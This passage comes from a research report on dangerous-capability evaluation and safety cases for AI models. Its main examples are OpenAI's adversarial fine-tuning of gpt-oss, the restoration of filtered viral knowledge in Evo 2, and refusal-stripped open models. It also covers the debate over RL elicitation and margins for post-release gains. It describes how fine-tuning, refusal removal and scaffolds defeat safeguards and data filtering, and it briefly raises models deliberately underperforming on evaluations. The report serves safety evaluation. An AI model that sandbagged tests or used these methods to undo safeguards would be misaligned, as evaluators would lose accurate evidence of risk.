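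The review was also narrow. METR saw an early draft with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the paper. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes its own weights for others to build on.

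METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the published paper differed from the draft on thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot see what it removed.

### From "below o3" to "safe to release"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after the adversarial training. The reasoning relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the tuned gpt-oss was generally no better. This is decent evidence about what OpenAI could do with the model in the summer of 2025, but release requires a broader claim that covers everyone who will ever have a copy.

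OpenAI's o3 may have been just below the High threshold in biology. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer system, as High. If o3 was that close, a model that matched it on SecureBio's tests might not have needed to improve much to reach High. OpenAI did not publish a safety margin for such improvement, even though its claim about gpt-oss, unlike its claim about o3, has no end date.

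The test is most informative about attackers who use known training methods, since few could put more effort into them than OpenAI did. It is weaker at ruling out capabilities that the testers missed. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their scaffolds basic, and that they did not try further pre-training, for example on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The test does not cover capabilities added later.

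There is some reason to expect these later gains to be moderate. Part of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, which an attacker can do only once, and the model already had extensive training in reasoning and tool use. But OpenAI did not turn this argument into a forecast that anyone could check.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do with other open models. It had not tuned those models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Tuning them would probably shrink any lead that gpt-oss had, which strengthens OpenAI's argument about added risk. But this does not help show that gpt-oss is below High, and if anything it suggests that the other models might also have been closer to High than their scores indicated.

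The result also depended on when OpenAI ran the comparison. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI used their results to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. gpt-oss might have looked like more of an advance if it had been released earlier.

If every developer measures a new model's added risk against the latest open models, a series of small steps could bring open models to the High level without any single release looking significant. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and urge developers to consider absolute risk too.

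### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

OpenAI's fine-tuning mostly built on what gpt-oss could already do. Outsiders have also restored part of an ability that developers had tried to leave out. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data so that the published model would be bad at working with them. Two studies from late 2025 tested whether fine-tuning could restore that ability.

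Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. On 12 held-out viral genomes, median perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

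The other test measured how well the models could predict which mutations would help a virus absent from all the training data escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59. The original and control models did no better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. So the fine-tuned model recovered some ability, but the existing tool would still give better predictions.

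Boyi Wei, who led the Princeton hacking study, also co-led the second study of Evo 2, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025). It found that recovery could take little compute. After less than one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, the model could predict sequences from a species left out of the fine-tuning data about as well as harmless DNA, provided the data included closely related species. The gains carried over poorly to more distant relatives. In one test on these, perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly.

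Fine-tuning also improved predictions of how mutations affect viruses. After about 29 GPU-hours, the average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, which is close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues got similar predictions from Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning it, so the released model's low score had understated what was already in its weights.

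A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues say that their findings do not directly show a real-world threat. Neither study produced or tested a virus. But both studies undermine the use of the released model's poor scores to judge what its users could make it do.

The contrast with gpt-oss may be because Evo 2 lacked a particular kind of publicly available data that fine-tuning could supply, while OpenAI's cyber training mostly gave gpt-oss more practice at things it had already practised. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries, not block them completely, and notes that this sort of fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents that can set up and run the training would reduce the skill needed.

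### Fine-tuned descendants in 2026

Experts now consider tests like OpenAI's necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include its potential for harm under malicious fine-tuning.

People have removed refusals from models, as OpenAI assumed they would. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models with refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, from January 2024 to March 2026. Others had repackaged them 8,164 times in compressed formats, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool appeared that could remove refusals with a single command.

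10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The totals are approximate because they come from keyword searches and an AI classifier, and because they count repositories, some of which may contain the same weights.

These numbers show that removing refusals is common, but they do not measure whether the modified models became better at anything dangerous. Many of the models are also small, and removing refusals from a weak model leaves it weak. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, compared with nearly 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

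People also fine-tune open models to add skills, often for ordinary purposes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws on about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models. Those it studies more closely include versions tuned for programming, using software tools and cybersecurity. They are not a random sample, because the selection favours well-documented models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face to versions that someone had fine-tuned on examples, and 16% to versions that had received further pre-training. Most of this work presumably has nothing to do with causing harm. But many outsiders evidently know how to do further pre-training, which OpenAI left out of its test of gpt-oss.

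## Whether a model's weights limit later gains

Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, perhaps because OpenAI had already given it plenty of similar training. This fits the broader claim that techniques applied after pre-training only bring out abilities a model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares the process to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then spends the season making the same car faster. One of its examples is OLMoE, an open-weight model whose developers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 while keeping most of the pre-training the same.

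A developer writing a safety case would like the model's weights to limit later gains, because evaluators could then look for that limit before release instead of predicting what people will invent afterwards. This would help most with open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw if a prediction turns out wrong.

Critics of the claim think that later training teaches specific skills. They point to large fine-tuning sets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, where maths scores improved with up to 14.3 million examples. According to Interconnects, though, most of the gain comes early in that training. The article accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is new, because the pre-training data may have included examples of it.

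### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to maths or programming problems. Researchers agree that this raises scores on a single attempt, but they disagree about whether the trained model can solve any problem that the base model (the model before this training) would not have solved with enough attempts.

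In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using maths, programming and visual problems. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a LLaMA model with 8 billion. They mostly had each model make between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem, then calculated pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

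On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

The table follows a single training run of the Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The new problems are similar to the ones it trained on, and MATH500 is a separate set of competition problems.

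| Model | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end, training had nearly tripled the single-attempt score on the new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5 points. But after 150 steps, the trained model scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 even at 256 attempts, as did versions that Yue and colleagues trained with five other algorithms. Their claim that base models consistently do better with many attempts is therefore too strong for their own data. They also argue that the base model could already produce all of the trained model's reasoning, but part of their evidence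 is a comparison of probabilities on only two problems.

Even if the base model's score at 256 attempts is a true ceiling, that ceiling is 69% for a model that scores 10% in an ordinary test. The model could therefore improve greatly after release without learning anything new.

One reason to expect such a ceiling, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, is that the model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no success to reinforce. The paper argues that a well-chosen curriculum can overcome this limit. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, can also overcome it. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

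The best-known reply, ProRL (2025), claims that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve when it runs for many more steps on a wider range of tasks. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and ProRL periodically resets that copy so that the model can keep moving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, describes a team that cancelled its planned long run after a shorter one. The trained model had solved 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the base model had solved 20, which the team took as a sign that more training would not help. Cancelling may have been a sensible way to save money, but it left ProRL's claim untested, and 30 problems are too few to detect a small expansion.

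Some work from 2026 supports the sceptics by examining what training changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the choices of base and trained models token by token. Where they differ most, the trained model usually picks a token that was already among the base model's top candidates. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

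This evidence supports a ceiling on later gains less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a solution depends on 20 particular token choices, and the base model makes each one a third of the time. Each choice is plausible, but the base model would make all 20 only once in about 3.5 billion attempts. Training that only re-ranks plausible tokens could make that solution the model's usual answer.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems that tool-using agents can solve. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed chained searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first identify the director. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching in each, the base model solved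 77 of 100 chained questions and the trained model solved 81.

The model newly solved five questions and lost one, for a net gain of four. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so some results change anyway. If the training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also call the gain on chained questions substantial and the gain on questions with two separate searches small, but the counts are the same for both types.

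Their better evidence comes from comparing two types of training. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. The two copies differed on ten of the chained questions, and the one trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of those. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained agents stay ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grows, unlike the models in the earlier maths studies.

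### Three small models with the same score

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that both sides are right, but about models with different starting abilities. If a model sometimes solves the whole task, training can make it succeed more often. If it has the necessary skills but doesn't combine them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks one of the skills, reinforcement alone will probably fail.

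Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Three small models, with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion weights, learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu then gave them 150 problems that required a chain of two to four operations. Each model made 64 attempts per problem and failed all 9,600.

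After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero. The third, Gemma 3, solved 48% of the problems on a single attempt, averaged over three training runs. Qu found in the logs that, before training, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

Neither test could have shown an evaluator which model would improve, because all three had the same scores on the separate operations and on the chains before the training. If we treat the attempts as independent, 9,600 failures rule out a success rate above about 0.03%. That is a much stricter test than most dangerous-capability evaluations, but it did not establish an upper limit on what Gemma could do after training.

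Missing skills did make a difference. Models that had learned only the first operation still scored zero after reinforcement learning. But when Qu first gave them 300 examples of complete chains, the same training raised their single-attempt scores to between 17% and 40%. An attacker with a few hundred worked examples could therefore achieve gains that reinforcement learning alone does not. These are toy tasks and very small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier systems, but the results show that models can score zero for quite different reasons.

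### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

Some of the base models' success at large k is luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess every number equally often, but a correct answer after hundreds of wrong ones is poor evidence of reasoning.

To check whether guessing explained the result, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME24 problems that looked guessable, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of those. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where passing a full set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore inflates the base models' scores but doesn't explain the whole effect.

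Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of this problem in *Beyond Pass@k*. On a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, the base model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. They propose counting only the questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, such as 20% (τ = 0.2).

On a harder version of the probability questions, the base model did well when τ was below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time τ reached 2.5%. Across five types of maths problem, it solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the best trained version.

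The choice of k can therefore change which side the results appear to support. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 together with pass@1, since training can raise one while lowering the other. For an inability claim, the relevant k is the number of attempts an attacker can make and check. An attacker who gets a single try at a live network benefits greatly from training that makes success more reliable, even if the base model would have succeeded eventually. In that case, it doesn't matter much whether the training added an ability or brought out one the model already had.

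### A thousand examples

A small fine-tuning run provides striking evidence that models have dormant abilities. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost roughly $14, excluding data preparation.

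Another technique, called budget forcing, extended the model's reasoning by blocking its stop signal and adding the word "Wait". The model then continued and sometimes corrected its mistakes.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

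On AIME24, that is a rise from 8 to 17 correct answers out of 30. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in pre-trained weights. This reading is reasonable, because it's hard to see how 1,000 examples could teach that much mathematics, especially when an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the Gemini answers correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. The model seems to have learned a way of working, such as trying an approach and going back to check it.

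But the examples came from Gemini, a stronger reasoning model, so this was distillation, which Yue and colleagues found could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Simpler ways of choosing 1,000 examples also gave much worse results on AIME24. Some of the gain may therefore have come from information that Gemini and the researchers supplied.

Muennighoff and colleagues let the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still could not match the modified model. This does not settle whether the original weights could already produce the correct answers, because majority voting misses correct answers that are rare. A better test would have been a pass@64 score, which counts a question as solved if any of 64 answers is correct, with a check for valid reasoning.

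A developer relying on the original model's scores has the same problem under either explanation, because anyone with the weights could have made the model much better at competition maths by preparing data carefully and spending about as much as a meal costs.

### Three limits

People who say that a model's weights limit what it can do may mean any of three things, and anyone who claims that a model can't do something needs to specify which they mean.

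The weakest limit that a model's weights could set is on possible output, meaning anything the model could ever write. This limit excludes almost nothing. When a language model chooses a token, it normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so almost any text that fits in its output has some chance of appearing, including a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has found. Common sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, but anyone running the weights can change those settings. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

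A more useful limit is on findable output, meaning what the model writes often enough for someone to obtain it at a realistic cost. The table compares two success rates, both of which would count as abilities the model already has if any probability above zero were enough. It assumes a cost of $10 per attempt, the average AISI paid for its long hacking attempts. The last row uses the number of attempts Gemma made at Qu's training problems.

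| | One success in a thousand | One success in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success | 2,995 | About 3 billion |
| Cost at $10 an attempt | About $30,000 | About $30 billion |
| Expected successes in 128,000 attempts | 128 | About 0.0001 |

A criminal group could pay $30,000 for an exploit, but hardly any state would spend $30 billion on one. The last row matters because reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from. Training would have plenty at a success rate of one in a thousand, but almost certainly none at one in a billion. Gemma's success rate rose from roughly one in 20,000, if it solved each of those six problems only once, to about one in two.

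The theory that training only brings out abilities a model already has gives developers little reassurance. Even if it is true, a success rate could still rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%, and that alone may make a harmless model dangerous. Finite testing cannot rule out such a rise because, as Qu points out, it cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one.

For real attacks, the most important limit is on what a whole system can do when the model has retrieval, tools and a way to check its work. If a model gets each step of a 30-step task right half the time, it will complete the task without retries about once in a billion attempts. For a 10-step task, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If a checker tests each step and lets the model retry it, the model needs two tries per step on average, so it finishes the 30-step task after about 60 tries in total.

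The weights are the same in both cases. The example assumes that every step has a reliable check and that a failure does no harm, which is rarely true on a defended network. It still explains why scaffolds such as Naptime could turn near-total failure into success, and why even a very accurate measurement of the model alone would not set an upper limit on what the whole system can do.

### Models that never learned the facts

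Checking each step helps little if the model lacks a fact it needs, and longer thinking does not seem to supply that fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 14 reasoning models with different amounts of thinking. Missing knowledge is therefore a good place to look for a limit that remains despite later efforts to improve the model.

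O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models deliberately. They trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of them, they removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Another version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed from the later part of the data.

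The researchers tested what the models had learned using harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the original four-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability.

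The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

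In s1, by contrast, 1,000 examples were enough to change a model's reasoning scores. A plausible explanation is that s1 taught a general habit that the model could apply to mathematics it already knew, while the biology questions required many separate facts. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require no special facts.

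This resistance has limits. The 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run this attack could easily run it for longer. They think getting good data would be harder, since the questions and documents they used cost their makers over $200,000. Their attacks also give only a lower bound on what someone else might recover. Evo 2, the filtered DNA model, regained some of its missing ability after much less training, though it is a different kind of model and the tests are not comparable.

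Supplying the information directly was far easier. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the input included the relevant abstract, much like the unfiltered model. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, could prevent this. But no defence or combination of defences held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

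This does not mean that a search engine would make the filtered models dangerous. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so the test mainly measured reading. Someone who can find the right paper may have little need for the model. A real project would involve choosing among sources, combining them and noticing what they leave out, none of which the study tested. It also used small models not trained as chatbots or agents.

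### Which forms of the claim survive

Weights alone do not fix what people can get out of a released model, so the claim that they limit later gains is false in its broadest form. An abstract supplied with a question adds information that was never in the weights, and with a checker, a model can routinely complete a chain of steps that it would almost never complete without one.

A narrower claim is fairly well supported, which is that standard reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do at least once in a few hundred attempts. The evidence comes mainly from models with up to 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. ProRL and the agent studies give reason to doubt that the claim holds for much longer training or for tool use. A developer could use this claim, but would have to report the model's score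 over hundreds of attempts as the upper bound and accept that later training may bring its single-attempt score close to that bound. The developer would also have to assume that nobody distils a stronger model into the released one.

The claim that a model's weights limit later gains is least useful for assessing hacking. Attackers can often check each step and repeat it, tools supply much of what the model lacks, and much of the skill lies in combining steps that the model can already do. A low score on complete attacks is more worrying if the model can do most of the parts than if it can do none of them. Qu proposes testing for this by giving the model the first few steps of a solution and measuring how often it finishes. A large improvement with each added step suggests that a scaffold or some training could let the model finish without that help.

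The claim that a model lacks an ability is best supported when the model is missing knowledge that is specific, hard to find and difficult to turn into training data. Unpublished laboratory know-how may qualify, since a search engine can't retrieve it and checking an answer may require an experiment. Facts in published papers don't qualify, because anyone who has the paper can include it in the model's input. Even when the missing knowledge does qualify, a low score on the released model is weak evidence by itself. A serious attempt to restore the ability by fine-tuning, with the best relevant documents also in the input, would be a much better test.

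## How safety cases leave room for later gains

If testing before release cannot establish a limit on what people will get a model to do, the safety case has to leave room for later gains. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues set out a template that a developer could use to argue that a model is not capable enough to create serious cyber risk. The template does not describe a particular model, but it breaks the argument into steps small enough to show where a later gain would undermine it.

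### From cyber risk down to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence supports them, and arguments are the reasons why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Every item has a label. For example, D8.1 is the first defeater on level 8.

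Most of the arguments either split a broad claim into parts or replace a hard-to-test claim with one that is easier to test. The table shows one line of argument from top to bottom.

| Label | Claim | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| C1.1 | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable |
| C2.1 | It poses none through conventional attacks | A separate claim, C2.2, covers new kinds of attack |
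| C3.1 | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical infrastructure | The developer has picked the easiest ways to cause serious harm |
| C4.1, C4.2 | It stays below a threshold on two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The puzzles and the threshold represent real attacks |
| C7.1 | It stayed below the threshold in a particular evaluation | The evaluators made no serious errors |
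| C7.x | The evaluators did not under-elicit its capabilities | No better method would have raised the score |

The argument starts with the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other kinds of hacking. To set the threshold, evaluators would ideally have non-experts and apprentices try the puzzles with only internet search. They could then estimate what score would amount to useful help.

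To support C7.x, evaluators have to show that they tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities (C8.1) and that the model did not deliberately underperform (C8.2). How hard they have to try depends on the attacker. If the attacker is skilled, they should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until the model no longer makes avoidable mistakes and further work improves its performance very little.

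Goemans and colleagues accept less effort when the attacker is unskilled. That seems too lenient, because an unskilled attacker can download a scaffold that a skilled person wrote. A later paper, *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), points out that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it.

### Where later gains enter

Because elicitation methods improve, the template has evaluators watch public sources for new ones (E8.2). They would follow leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench for software repair and Cybench for hacking, along with code-sharing sites and research papers. Evaluators who did this would have noticed Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize published its score. But a method appears on a leaderboard only after someone has built it, often for a different task, so the evaluators would still have to try it on their own hacking puzzles.

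Defeater D8.1 is that some people also have reasons to keep their improvements secret. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had no reason to publish the scaffold they built around Claude, and security companies make money from theirs.

Evaluators can fine-tune a model to show that they have brought out most of its ability. Defeater D8.2 is that a state may have better examples to train it on, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues use "asset gain" for capability that comes from combining a model with restricted data, expertise or equipment. They suggest that it could be large, since specialised data has given gains equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute.

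That figure comes from Davidson and colleagues, apparently from the curve-fitted estimate for Minerva, the maths model. Even the better-supported lower bound of 67 would exceed most safety margins.

For both defeaters, Goemans and colleagues propose "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", low enough that an improvement after release would not necessarily make the model dangerous. They don't say how low that is or how to calculate it.

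The argument is incomplete without the size of the allowance for later gains. Claim C5.2 in the template is that the threshold matches what people at different skill levels can really do. A developer that lowers the threshold to allow for later gains gives up that match on purpose, so it must justify the size of the gap separately. The template has no claim under which that justification would fit.

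Later additions are also hard to classify as under-elicitation. The template assumes, without evidence, that the only important sources of under-elicitation are weak testing and deliberate underperformance (C8.x). Evaluators could do everything possible on release day, satisfy every claim on level 8, and still see the score exceed the threshold when someone publishes a better scaffold four months later.

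*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from specialists in safety engineering and law, finds a related fault in C2.2, the claim about new kinds of attack. Goemans and colleagues support the claim with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks and can revise the safety case or take the model offline. The critics object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Monitoring for new attacks does not show that they will be harmless, just as watching leaderboards does not show that the next entry will leave the model below its threshold.

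### Four kinds of allowance

In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues imagine a developer that allows for one year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts, and for further training with "over 10%" of the pre-training compute. If improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

If we read the training allowance as 10% of the original training, it would be too small to cover a well-funded attacker. For gpt-oss-120b, that much training would cost about $420,000 at $2 per chip-hour, less than half of what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend.

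The table compares four ways of leaving room. A developer can combine them, as Buhl and colleagues do.

| Allowance | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in training compute | Release a model only if a version with six times the compute would still be below the threshold | Later gains convert into compute, and together they stay below the chosen factor |
| Lower threshold | Act at 35 solved tasks when 50 would be dangerous | The developer can predict gains in points on this test |
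| Expiry date | Let the claim lapse after six months without a new test | Gains arrive slowly, and the developer can still act when the claim lapses |
| Stronger tests | Put more into elicitation than any expected attacker could | The evaluators know who the attackers are and can match their methods and data |

A margin in compute and a lower threshold describe the same distance if we know how scores rise with training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds b points, a margin of K times the compute is worth

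b × log₁₀ K points.

In the earlier calculation for process-based feedback on a maths test, b was about 8.7, so a sixfold margin would equal about 7 points. On a test where b is 30, the same margin would equal 23 points. A developer that fixes its margin in compute therefore leaves room for a different number of points on each test. If it fixes the margin at 10 points instead, those points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on another.

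Lower thresholds also cause false alarms. In the invented example from the first section, a threshold of 26 instead of 50 would have allowed for all 24 tasks gained after release, but it would also have stopped models that nobody ever improves by that much. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on (D5.1). The same pressure could lead them to choose a small margin.

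An expiry date on a safety case makes forecasting easier because the developer only has to predict gains up to that date. METR did something similar when it limited its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the next six months. But an expiry date is of little use for an open-weight model, because copies stay in use after the claim expires.

Stronger tests get expensive if evaluators rely on running more trials. Suppose an attacker can make N independent attempts, and the evaluators want to be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if every trial fails, they need about 58 × N trials, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at $10 each spends $10,000, while the evaluators would have to spend about $584,000 to test a single task.

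Evaluators can use fewer resources by giving the model advantages in the test that most attackers could not, such as hints, expert help or better training. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, but only with the methods available in mid-2025.

### A sixfold margin, worked through

Suppose a developer leaves a margin of six times the training compute. After release, someone adds a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, meaning it helps as much as five times the training compute would. The model stays below the threshold, with a remaining margin of 6/5, or 1.2 times the compute.

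Someone else then adds a second technique that is also worth 5 by itself. If the two effects multiply, the total is 25, about four times the margin. A developer that checked each technique separately would have found both acceptable.

In practice, two fivefold gains may combine to less or more than 25-fold. Lifland and colleagues represented this with an exponent, here called e, so that the total is 5 × 5ᵉ.

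| Exponent e | How the techniques combine | Total gain | Within the margin of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The second adds nothing | 5 | Yes |
| 0.11 | The second adds very little | 6 | Just |
| 0.3 | They overlap heavily | 8 | No |
| 0.6 | They overlap partly | 13 | No |
| 1 | They multiply in full | 25 | No |
| 1.3 | They reinforce each other | 41 | No |

So the margin covers both techniques only if the second adds almost nothing to the first, which can happen when both correct the same mistakes.

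One technique can make another more useful, as Naptime's scaffold did for extra attempts on the memory corruption tasks. Attackers can also try several combinations of techniques and keep the best, so an average over all combinations would understate what they achieve.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues expect basic additions, such as simple tools, to help less as models improve, but they think complex systems of agents can help more when the underlying model is strong. If they are right, a safety margin based on gains from older models could be too small for a newer one.

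A developer can also estimate when the margin will run out. If each year's new techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by r, a sixfold margin lasts ln 6 / ln r years. The table uses yearly rates from the earlier section on compute.

| Estimated rate | Growth per year | How long a sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's informal estimate | 3-fold | About 20 months |
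| Lifland and colleagues, lowest | 4-fold | About 16 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, preferred | 10-fold | About 9 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, highest | 40-fold | About 6 months |

No good evidence supports any of these rates. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but one very good scaffold could use up the whole margin as soon as someone published it.

### Margins in company policies

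Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used a compute margin. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to leave a sixfold buffer before the next level of danger, which was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

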